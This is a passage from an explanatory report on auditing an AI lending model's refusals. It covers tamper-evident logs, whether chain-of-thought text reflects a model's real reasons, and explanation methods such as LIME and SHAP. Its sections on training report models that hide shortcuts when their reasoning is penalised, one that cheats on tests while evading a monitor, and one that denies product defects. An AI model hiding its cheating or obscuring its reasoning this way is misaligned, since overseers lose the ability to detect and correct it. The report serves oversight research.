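| 1 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 31 | 63 | 57 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 | 98 |
| 4 | 65 | 13 | 59 |

The original fingerprint of record 2 is 3 × 44 + 31 = 163, which leaves 63. After the change it is 3 × 44 + 25 = 157, which leaves 57, and both later fingerprints change as well. If the editor leaves the old fingerprints in place, the auditor can recompute the chain and find that it breaks at record 2. (The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing record 3 to 45 as well would bring its fingerprint back to 16. SHA-256 exists to make that sort of repair impracticable.)

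The software by Ojewale and colleagues works this way, but it uses SHA-256 instead of the toy rule and has a checking function that reports the first mismatch. Replaying the chain can't prove that a log is intact if the operator has sole control of it, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log. The lender could replace the old fingerprints with 57, 98 and 59 and present an unbroken chain. It could also delete record 4, and the first three would still form a valid chain. Anchoring the log with an outside timestamping or transparency service, which Ojewale and colleagues also mention, addresses this problem.

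In the example, the lender would send the number 13 to an outsider on the evening of 3 March. This number is a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that ties the lender to all four records without disclosing them. When the auditor recomputes the altered chain in September and gets 59, comparing it with the outsider's 13 reveals that the log was changed. The outsider could be a regulator, an audit firm or a timestamping company, as long as the lender cannot secretly persuade it to replace the number.

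Checking a single record this way is awkward, because the auditor needs every later record to get from record 2 to the final fingerprint. With 50,000 refusals, that means handling the files of thousands of people who have not complained. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. Under the same toy rule:

1. Records 1 and 2 combine to give 3 × 44 + 31 = 163, or 63.
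2. Records 3 and 4 combine to give 3 × 27 + 65 = 146, or 46.
3. Those two results combine to give 3 × 63 + 46 = 235, or 35. This is the *root*, which the lender lodges with the outsider.

To check the applicant's record, the auditor asks the lender for that record (31), its neighbour (44) and the result for the other pair (46), and recomputes the root from them. With the original income the root is 35, which matches the lodged value. With the altered income the first pair gives 57, and the root is 3 × 57 + 46 = 217, or 17 when only the last two digits are kept. In a real tree the lender fingerprints each record before combining them, so the auditor would receive the neighbour's fingerprint instead of the neighbour's income. A tree of 50,000 records has sixteen levels above the records, so the auditor needs sixteen fingerprints, or 512 bytes, to check any one of them.

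A commitment can reveal changes to a record only if they were made after the lender lodged the commitment. If the lender lodges one every midnight, its staff can rewrite the day's records until then. If it lodges one only when the auditor arrives in September, the commitment can't show whether records from March were changed before that.

### False records and missing ones

The March reasoning text is misleading because it mentions income and credit history but not the postcode. Even if the lender hashes that text, chains it, puts it in a tree and lodges the root within seconds, the cryptography can show only that the record is the one the lender made in March, not that it was true.

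A decision can also be missing from the log entirely. Suppose the lender never logs its refusal of the applicant. The log then contains incomes of 44, 27 and 65. The chain is unbroken and the outsider holds the correct root, so an auditor who sees only the log has no reason to suspect a fourth case.

The evidence that a case is missing has to come from outside the log, and applicants are well placed to hold it. When an application arrives, the lender can send back a signed receipt with the next number in sequence and a fingerprint of the application as submitted. Our applicant gets number 2. If the lender later drops the case, it has three main ways to hide the omission:

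- It can leave number 2 out, so that the log runs 1, 3, 4 and anyone can see the gap.
- It can renumber the later cases, in which case applicants 3 and 4 hold receipts that no longer match the log.
- It can put someone else's case under number 2. When our applicant asks for proof that the case is in the tree, the fingerprint on the receipt does not match.

Applicants can also use the receipt to detect some false records. An applicant who submitted an income of €31,000 can show that a logged input of €25,000 is wrong, even if the lender changed the figure before lodging its first root. The applicant cannot check the reasoning text this way, because they did not write it.

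A lender should issue each receipt when the application arrives, because if it waits until it has decided, it can withhold receipts from the people it wants to hide. It should also publish how many receipts it issued each day. Applicants should be able to check the day's root directly with the outsider, since otherwise the lender could show them one log and the auditor another. Even then, the scheme relies on people keeping their receipts and coming forward, and it misses anyone whom a broker or the lender's website turned away before they could apply.

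Software sometimes drops records, so a gap in the log does not prove that the lender hid something. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) simulated a warehouse robot that logs each decision, and 5 of 500 records went missing when writing to the log took too long. Temel built such failures into the simulation, so the rate means little for a lender. The auditor should compare the missing cases with the logged ones before drawing conclusions. If most of the missing cases are refusals from three districts, random faults are an unlikely explanation.

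### Proving a decision or an explanation without showing the model

The lender may refuse to show the auditor its model. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed a solution that combines commitments with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

Under this scheme, the lender would commit to its decision rule before any applications arrive. For each case, it would commit to the applicant's data, announce the result, and then publish a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the announced result. The applicant or the auditor could check the proof without seeing the rule or anyone else's data. If the rule involves chance, the random numbers must come from a source that no interested party controls.

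Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity. The lender cannot write a special rule for an applicant it dislikes, or change the rule afterwards to fit a decision. But a regular rule can still refuse everyone from a poor district, or be one that nobody understands. The lender could also commit to data that differs from what the applicant sent, unless the applicant can check it against a receipt.

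*ExpProof*, published by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues in 2025, extended the idea to explanations. It addresses the problem, raised by Bordt and colleagues, that an operator in a dispute has reasons to give a misleading explanation. The system covers versions of LIME, a widely used method that makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in the formula serve as the explanation. With *ExpProof*, an operator can prove that it computed those weights correctly from the model it had committed to, while keeping the model secret. This prevents the operator from explaining a different model that looks fairer, or removing a weight, such as the one for postcode, from the explanation it sends.

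The proof shows that a LIME explanation was computed correctly, but the explanation may still describe the model poorly for some applicants. Yadav and colleagues tested *ExpProof* on neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined), which are very different from a language model that reads whole application files. Proving that a computation was done correctly generally takes far more computing than running it.

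The invented lender would gain little from such a proof for its September letter, because the proof would only show that the committed model wrote "your income was too low", which nobody disputes. It would be more useful to prove that the committed model approves the same file with a different postcode, since the applicant could then learn how the postcode affected the decision without seeing the model. An auditor who can inspect the model in confidence and run that test directly has little need for the cryptography. It is more useful to applicants, who usually have to rely on an official's account of what the model does.

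### Storage, delay, privacy and secrets

ISO/IEC warns that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. These burdens depend mainly on how often the system makes decisions. Temel's simulated robot made ten decisions a second and produced 2 to 5 kilobytes of records for each, or 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Temel estimates that six months of logs from 100,000 such robots would take up more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) before compression. Compression might reduce this to 2 to 5 petabytes, but nobody has tested that at scale.

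A lender makes far fewer decisions. Even at a generous one megabyte per case for the application text, the bureau reply and the reasoning, 50,000 refusals a year would take 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. An auditor will also want the approvals for comparison, and logging them might multiply the storage several times without making it expensive.

Mahale's list includes the probabilities from which the model drew each token, or a sufficient summary of them, because they allow a closer comparison between the original run and a replay. For a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, at two bytes per probability, storing them all would take 400 megabytes for each refusal and 20 terabytes a year. Keeping only the probabilities of the twenty most likely tokens at each position would take roughly 12 gigabytes a year. Mahale calls this the most expensive requirement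 and the one operators are most likely to negotiate down, and says that dropping it makes some estimates of cause less precise but still possible. It seems the right requirement for the lender to drop first.

Replaying a decision also requires the old model, because a fingerprint only identifies it. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 200 gigabytes per version, which a lender running its own model can afford to store. A lender that rents its model needs the vendor to promise to keep the old version available.

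Keeping full records causes little delay. It took Temel's simulated system 0.12 milliseconds per decision. A lender whose model spends several seconds processing a file would not notice that, but it would notice the wait for a zero-knowledge proof.

Privacy is the more serious problem. A full log holds tens of thousands of people's payslips, debts and addresses, and whatever the model inferred about them, which makes it an obvious target for thieves. It also records how often each loan officer overrides the model, which a manager could use to monitor staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging data about events rather than raw text, removing personal details where possible, and recording who looks at the log. But an auditor cannot replay a decision from a fingerprint, so a log that follows this advice strictly is of little use for investigating an applicant's complaint.

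A workable compromise is to keep the personal contents in an encrypted store that few people can access and put only fingerprints in the chain or tree. Mahale's specification allows this if the contents stay retrievable for the whole retention period. The lender should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who sees the fingerprint of an income could hash every plausible income until one matched. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the contents and the random number. The fingerprint stays in the tree so that the other records can still be verified, but it no longer reveals anything.

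A similar arrangement can protect trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to share its log could publish a signed pointer to an entry, with the model version and fingerprints of the relevant files. The lender's auditor could then confirm, without seeing the model's internals, that the vendor supplied the same model in March that it had evaluated and approved. To test the postcode's effect, somebody would still have to run the model.

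The hardest conflict is over how long to keep these records. Mahale wants execution records to last as long as the technical documentation, which under the AI Act means ten years, and asks whether data protection law would allow that but does not answer. It would be hard to justify keeping payslips for ten years from people who never got a loan. The lender could keep model versions, prompts, approvals and fingerprints for ten years, since most of them contain no personal data, and keep each applicant's file only as long as a complaint or lawsuit remains possible. Once the file was deleted, an auditor could still establish which system was deciding loans in March but could no longer rerun this applicant's case.

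## Judging whether a model's recorded reasoning shows why it decided

If the commitments match, the March reasoning text is genuine, but the auditor still has to judge whether it gives the real reasons for the refusal. The text cites the size of the repayments and the thin credit history. In the auditor's tests, however, raising the income changed nothing, and changing the postcode, which the text never mentions, reversed the refusal.

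Most research on this problem uses multiple-choice questions instead of loan files, so that researchers can plant a cause of the model's answer and check whether it appears in the model's recorded reasoning.

### Three tests of reasoning text

The commonest test inserts a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
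3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. Read the chain of thought. If it says the hint influenced the answer, count it as faithful. Otherwise, count it as unfaithful.

In the second test, the researcher replaces the whole chain of thought with filler (three dots) and has the model answer again. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the text, and the researcher counts the reasoning as unfaithful. The lender's auditor could give the model the March file followed by "..." and see whether it still refuses the loan.

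The third test tries to remove the information in one reasoning step from the model. The researcher takes a sentence such as "the credit history is thin" and retrains the model until it is much less likely to produce that sentence, while trying to keep its other behaviour unchanged. The model then answers without writing any reasoning. If its answer changes, the step matched something the model relies on, and one such step is enough for the whole text to count as faithful. The test needs full access to the model and applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. It is also slow, taking from hours to more than a week in the experiments below.

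Zaman and Srivastava ran all three tests on small models from Meta and Google, using science and general-knowledge questions. The hints were the professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, and black squares marking the answer. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random variation could not explain a changed answer. The hint test classed about 80% or more of the reasoning texts as unfaithful for every model, question set and hint, and nearly all of them for the tags and squares.

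They then gave the other two tests only to the texts that had failed. Some of the results:

| Model and hint | Question set | Passed the filler test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, black squares | ARC-Easy | 61% of 95 | 97% of 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, professor | StrategyQA | 18% of 68 | 84% of 56 |
| Gemma 3 4B, professor | ARC-Easy | 45% of 1,181 | 34% of 711 |
| Gemma 3 4B, professor | StrategyQA | 0% of 83 | 0% of 83 |

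The two Gemma rows have the same model and hint, but nearly half the texts pass the filler test on one set of questions and none pass on the other. A published finding about a model's faithfulness may therefore not hold for other questions, so an auditor would have to run the tests on loan files.

Larger models did somewhat better. On one question set, the failure rate on the hint test fell to about 65% for Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and up to 72% of its failures passed the filler test.

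The hint test used another language model to judge whether each text admitted the hint's influence, and it judged poorly. On 100 texts that the researchers also marked by hand, the reported error rates imply that the researchers found an admission in about 16 texts and the judge in about 14, with only 5 in both groups. These errors have little effect on the overall failure rate because the two totals are close. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other tests on texts with no hint-related words, the results barely changed.

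### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the recorded reasoning that fails the hint test is incomplete rather than unfaithful. They reason that a model that omits the hint only for brevity should sometimes include it when it writes out its reasoning again, whereas further attempts should not make the hint appear if the reasoning misdescribes the computation.

They generated 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. If *n* texts switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, the estimate for one question is

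1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma reached almost 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With tags and black squares, extra attempts made little difference for the small models, although Qwen3 32B improved with every kind of hint.

A model can score high on this measure even if it rarely mentions the hint. If only 5 of 100 texts mention it, a random sample of 16 of them has a 59% chance of including at least one mention. The lender has only one text from March, so the relevant figure is the 5% chance that a single text mentions the hint. The authors also suggest that models treat a person's advice, but not a tag, as something to acknowledge. A postcode in an application file looks more like a tag, so an auditor could replay the March decision many times and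 never see the postcode mentioned.

The March text's remark about credit history is true, but its remark about income is unfaithful, and the text is incomplete because it omits the postcode. If it were only incomplete, the auditor could accept the stated reasons and search for others. Because one stated reason is false, the auditor has to test each of them.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning text, by mixing inputs with texts written for other inputs. For the lender, the auditor would run the file with each postcode and supply each of the two reasoning texts, neither of which mentions an address. With invented numbers:

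| Postcode in the file | Reasoning text supplied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Across town | Written for the across-town file | 20% |
| Poor district | Written for the across-town file | 35% |
| Across town | Written for the poor-district file | 70% |

The postcode's direct effect, measured by changing only the postcode, is 15 percentage points. Its effect through the reasoning, measured by changing only the text, is 50 points. Here the postcode affects the decision mainly by making the model write a harsher assessment of the same credit history. Similarly, the religious sentence in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues changed how a model described the same debt ratio.

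With the professor hint, this indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every question set, even though the texts did not mention the hint. With metadata tags, the direct effect was generally larger. These results are evidence that reasoning text can affect a model's answer. They also show why passing the filler test gives the lender little reassurance, since a text can be essential to a refusal without naming the factor that shaped it.

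### When the answer comes before the reasoning

In the March log, the reasoning comes before the word "refuse", but this order doesn't show that the reasoning led to the decision. The model may already have been likely to refuse before it wrote anything.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). They asked each model four kinds of yes-or-no questions and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at the last point before the reasoning began. Using 500 training questions, they averaged the activations separately for those the model eventually answered "yes" and those it answered "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then used that direction to predict the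 model's answers to 500 new questions.

The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
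| Does this conclusion about the order of objects follow? | 0.688–0.878 |

Prediction was weakest on the ordering task, where written reasoning helped most. The reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that the models worked out those answers while writing. On the other tasks, they often did not need the text. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But the early answers could still change. Substituting a misleading chain of thought changed between 52% and 78% of answers about anachronisms.

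Cox and colleagues also tested whether the early activations produce the answer or only predict it. They steered the models by adding the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations at each step of writing. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size. After steering, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new answer. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, but then wrote that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In a random sample of 200 steered texts, a judge model classed 47 as valid arguments from false facts, 40 as true facts followed by a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both faults.

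A record made in real time can therefore be a rationalisation, but this evidence has limits. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. With GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering, prediction was much weaker on three of the four tasks and steering had a negligible effect on all four. A lender that uses a reasoning model therefore has a better case for trusting its log than a lender that tells an ordinary model to think step by step.

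A model needs to reason less about cases it finds easy. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that when a small model was already confident of an answer, it tended to write less, give fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives and keep its initial answer. This is a correlation, mainly from one model on common-sense questions. Still, if the lender's model rejects some files in two sentences without discussing approval, it would be sensible to test those first.

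### How training changes the log

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning could reveal cheating on coding tasks far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. They also warn that training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop writing about what it does.

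Google found a case of this in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the training reward without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

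Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, then every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not feed into any product.

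A well-meaning lender could train a model to leave a reason for its decisions out of its recorded reasoning. Compliance staff might notice the model writing "the applicant lives in a high-risk district" and train it to avoid such remarks. If the training penalises the remark but not the refusal, the model may learn to omit the remark and still refuse the applicant.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes, in at least its second such incident. Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising certain words only in a model's final output could also affect its reasoning. A lender that trains its model to keep postcodes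 out of customer letters could therefore lose them from its reasoning logs too.

Less obvious training choices can also affect whether a model's reasoning matches its behavior. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The reasoning matched the cheating in one run, but not in the other, which included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is only one pair of runs, but few auditors would think to ask about the penalty.

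An auditor should ask the lender, and the vendor if there is one, whether any reward or penalty has ever depended on the reasoning text or on words in the letters, and for which model versions. The answer for one version may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that several ordinary ways of improving models make them better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning or at controlling what that reasoning contains. It concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, although its measures of both abilities are imperfect. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (September 2026) reported that safety researchers already saw less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. If the lender upgrades its model between March and September, the newer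 logs may contain less of the reasoning even if both versions make the same decisions.

### Training for more informative reasoning

Training can also push the other way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. Applied to the lender, the method would have the model process the same file several times and produce several pairs of reasoning text and decision. The reward for each text is

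log *p*(decision | file, its own text) − log [average of *p*(decision | file, text) over all the texts].

If the model refuses with probability 0.9 after reading its own text and 0.6 on average across the texts, the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If the text makes no difference, the reward is zero. The researchers focus training on the least informative texts. They also penalise the model for changing which output follows a given text, so that it cannot easily turn its reasoning into a private code.

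They tried this on models whose reasoning earlier training had degraded:

- One model had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor, a second model that read its reasoning. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead brought the catch rate to just 3.9%.
- A customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining ones, up from 39.5%.
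- A third model had learned to write very short reasoning. Retraining recovered 56.3% of the lost quality on one set of science questions but only 23.6% on a mathematics test.

The paper's summary says the method recovers "most or all" of the loss, which somewhat overstates the first and last of these results. But the method clearly helps, and there is some evidence that it makes reasoning more faithful. Before retraining, the programming model often described a general solution and then wrote code that hard-coded the test answers. Afterwards, its description more often matched its code.

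Much of the gain came from changed behaviour. The programming model cheated in 86.3% of cases before the retraining and 26.6% after it. If the lender retrained its model this way in the summer, the September version might record its reasons more openly partly because it was making different decisions. Its logs would be little help in explaining the refusal in March.

A more basic problem for this audit is that a model could earn the reward without mentioning the postcode. The reward depends on how well the text predicts the decision, and "income is far too low, refuse" predicts a refusal extremely well.

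*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a reward closer to what the auditor needs. A second model reads the first model's reasoning for one input and predicts what the first model would answer if the input changed. The first model receives a reward when the prediction is right. If the reasoning gave income as the reason for a refusal, the second model would predict another refusal after a change of postcode. That prediction would be wrong when the first model approved the application.

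This training raised the second model's score for detecting whether a planted cue had influenced an answer. The gain was 35 points, on a measure that combines catching real influence with avoiding false alarms. It was only 2 points on more varied changes to the questions. The improvement also did not carry over from cues that favoured an answer to cues that argued against one. A lender would therefore have to include changes of address in the training, and check separately that the model reports the address when it counts against an applicant as well as when it helps.

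### What a factor's presence or absence tells the auditor

If the March text had mentioned the postcode, the auditor would know that the model had the postcode and had written about it. That would be a good reason to test the postcode's effect, but it wouldn't prove that the postcode affected the decision, because the mention could be a sentence like "the applicant's district should not affect this decision". A stated factor deserves more weight when the model needed to write it down to get the answer, as in a long repayment calculation. Even then, the auditor should check whether removing or changing that step alters the decision.

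A factor's absence from the recorded reasoning is weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose that postcode decided 200 of 1,000 refusals, and that it appears in the reasoning for 20% of those cases and 5% of the others. These figures are invented, though the 20% is in line with the better results on the hint test. The postcode would then appear in 80 texts, and it would have decided half of those cases. It would also have decided 160 of the 920 cases where it doesn't appear, or 17%. Before reading anything, the auditor would have put the chance that postcode decided a given case at 20%, so finding no mention of it barely changes the estimate.

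The lender might offer to fix this by telling the model that its reasoning is being logged. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried that on 11 models available in December 2025. They mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials normally and in 21.8% after the warning, a difference small enough to be chance. (These figures include trials in which the model ignored the hint, where silence may have been perfectly honest.)

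Ordering the models to report any hint brought the rate to 100%. They also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. With those rates, the lender's 1,000 texts would look like this:

| Log | Texts that mention postcode | Postcode decided | Texts that do not | Postcode decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 40 (50%) | 920 | 160 (17%) |
| Model told to report it | 746 | 200 (27%) | 254 | 0 (0%) |

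If the log didn't mention the postcode, that would now be some evidence that the model hadn't used it, but a mention would be very weak evidence that it had. Real results would probably be less clear-cut. Mehta found reporting rates of only 85% to 90% with a wider range of hints, and detected reports partly by searching for words such as "hint", so replies like "I see no hints" may have been wrongly counted as reports. The instruction also changed the models' answers. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the rate at which the models followed misleading hints rose by 23.7 points. A lender that tells its model to look for the postcode and report it could therefore make the model rely on the postcode more.

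## Producing an explanation on request and knowing how it can mislead

The postcode does not appear in the March text, so an auditor who suspects that it influenced the refusal may ask the lender for another explanation. The lender can use any of several standard methods to produce one, and different methods can give different reasons for the same decision.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose the lender's model gives each file a score, and the lender refuses anything below 600. The applicant scored 580. These are invented scores from the March model for the applicant's file and seven altered versions of it:

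| Income | Credit history | Postcode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| €31,000 | 14 months | Own | 580 |
| €45,000 | 14 months | Own | 580 |
| €31,000 | 5 years | Own | 620 |
| €31,000 | 14 months | Across town | 620 |
| €45,000 | 5 years | Own | 660 |
| €31,000 | 5 years | Across town | 660 |
| €45,000 | 14 months | Across town | 680 |
| €45,000 | 5 years | Across town | 700 |

A higher income does nothing for this applicant by itself. It helps only if the credit history or the postcode changes too.

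Research on credit scoring mostly studies two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case:

1. Make many altered copies of the file, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and have the model *f* score each one.
2. Give each copy a weight π*ᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*²/σ²), where *dᵢ* is its distance from the original, so that closer copies count for more.
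3. Find the constant *b* and coefficients *w* that minimise Σ π*ᵢ* (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *b* − *w*·*zᵢ*)², plus a penalty that keeps the formula short.

The largest coefficients are the explanation. We can try this on the table by using the eight files as the copies, marking each field 1 if it has the applicant's own value and 0 if not, and leaving out the penalty. With a tiny σ, only the original and the files with a single change count, and the coefficients are 0 for income, −40 for history and −40 for postcode. With a huge σ, all eight files count equally, and the coefficients are −35, −45 and −55. Whether income appears in the explanation therefore depends on σ, a technical setting that few applicants will have heard of.

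SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide up the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score. It starts from a reference applicant, switches in the real applicant's details one at a time, and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order. For feature *j* out of *m* features, the share is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)],

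where the sum covers every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. If the reference is the last row of the table, the gap is −120 points, of which income gets −30, history −40 and postcode −50. Income gets a quarter of the gap even though raising it would not change this applicant's score. With 20 features the table would have over a million rows, so in practice software usually approximates the shares.

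A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to an applicant's file that would reverse the decision. Starting from the file *x*, the lender looks for the file *x*′ that gets a different decision at the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′). If distance means the number of fields changed, a longer credit history and a different postcode are equally small changes, and either would reverse the decision. To choose between them, someone has to decide how to weigh months of credit history against a change of postcode.

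The lender can also ask the language model why it refused, which is how the lender got its September letter about low income. This takes one run of the model and no mathematics.

| Method | What the lender needs from March |
|---|---|
| LIME | The exact input and a working copy of the model |
| SHAP | The same, plus a reference population |
| Counterfactual explanation | The input, a working copy of the model and the cut-off of 600 |
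| Asking the model | The input, the decision, the model and its instructions |

To repeat a LIME or SHAP result, an auditor also needs the settings. The last row has the fewest requirements in practice, because a language model will write a convincing letter even if the lender has only the decision "refuse".

### What an honest lender can get wrong

If the lender updated its model over the summer and runs any of these methods on the new version, the result explains the decision the new version would make. That explanation can be wrong about the March decision even if both versions refuse the applicant. Bordt and colleagues trained two different kinds of model on a public set of German credit records and generated counterfactual explanations for a typical person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. In a medical dataset, two models agreed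 on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients on whom they agreed. Updating a model usually changes it less than switching to another kind, so these figures probably overstate the lender's problem. The letter should still state which version the explanation is based on.

Different methods also give different explanations of the same model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit-risk data and found that their top ten features had eight in common, but in a different order. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper suggests using the methods to identify important features, but not to rank them. This makes it hard for lenders in the United States to use them to pick out the *principal* reasons for a refusal, as they are required to do.

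*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. This is sensible when the lender is honest, but agreement is weaker evidence when someone may have built the model to mislead several methods at once.

Some explanations change even when the case does not. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the case, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that its results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of features more than grouping ages into bands did. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both methods on census data, giving LIME a robustness score of 18 and SHAP 14, where anything below 50 counts as highly unstable. A method that reads the inside of a neural network scored 85. LIME's stability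 also varied with the type of model it was explaining. On the German credit records, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored it at 0.79 for one common type and 0.64 for another.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that this instability is unavoidable when a simple formula approximates a complex model, and that an explanation which varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none. Two neighbours with nearly identical files could both be refused and told to fix different things. Leonelli proposes leaving the reasoning to a probability network that experts specify in advance and anyone can inspect. The language model would only read the file and write up the result. The proposal has not yet solved how to translate free text into the network's variables, and it would not help with decisions already made.

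Even a perfectly stable method leaves the lender to choose among true explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data. This is one reason Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design". They argue that these explanations are not unique, often do not reveal the actual reasons and are a poor guide to what a person should do next. This criticism applies more to LIME and SHAP than to a tested counterfactual, which is at least a true statement about how the model behaves.

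### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the model is cheap, and two studies from 2026 measured what the lender gives up in exchange.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and a small Llama model) decide whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. They compared the models' own explanations with those from methods that alter the records and watch the decision. Across ten datasets, they scored rankings by deleting the fields ranked highest and measuring how fast accuracy fell, and scored counterfactuals by whether the suggested change really reversed the answer. For explanations at the level of whole fields:

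| Measure | Models' own explanations | Explanations from testing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Suggested change reversed the decision | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The second measure favours the testing methods because they search until the answer changes. They also did clearly better on the first measure, which is a fairer comparison.

Testing uses far more tokens, because each altered record needs another run of the model. The researchers therefore built a hybrid called Ellmer. It prompts the model in three different ways to list the fields that mattered, keeps the fields that appear most often in its answers, and tests changes only to those. The right-hand column of the table shows the hybrid's results. The paper reports token savings of up to tenfold in its summary but ten- to a hundredfold in its results.

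The shortcut is dangerous for this lender because the text its model produces mentions income and credit history but never mentions addresses. A hybrid would therefore probably test those two fields and not the postcode. An auditor who uses a hybrid should add the postcode, and any other suspect field, by hand.

The study also found that, under two of the three prompt styles, Claude's own explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong. Giving it worked examples mostly removed the difference. If the same happened in lending, the explanations would be least faithful for people whose applications were wrongly decided, who have the best grounds for complaint.

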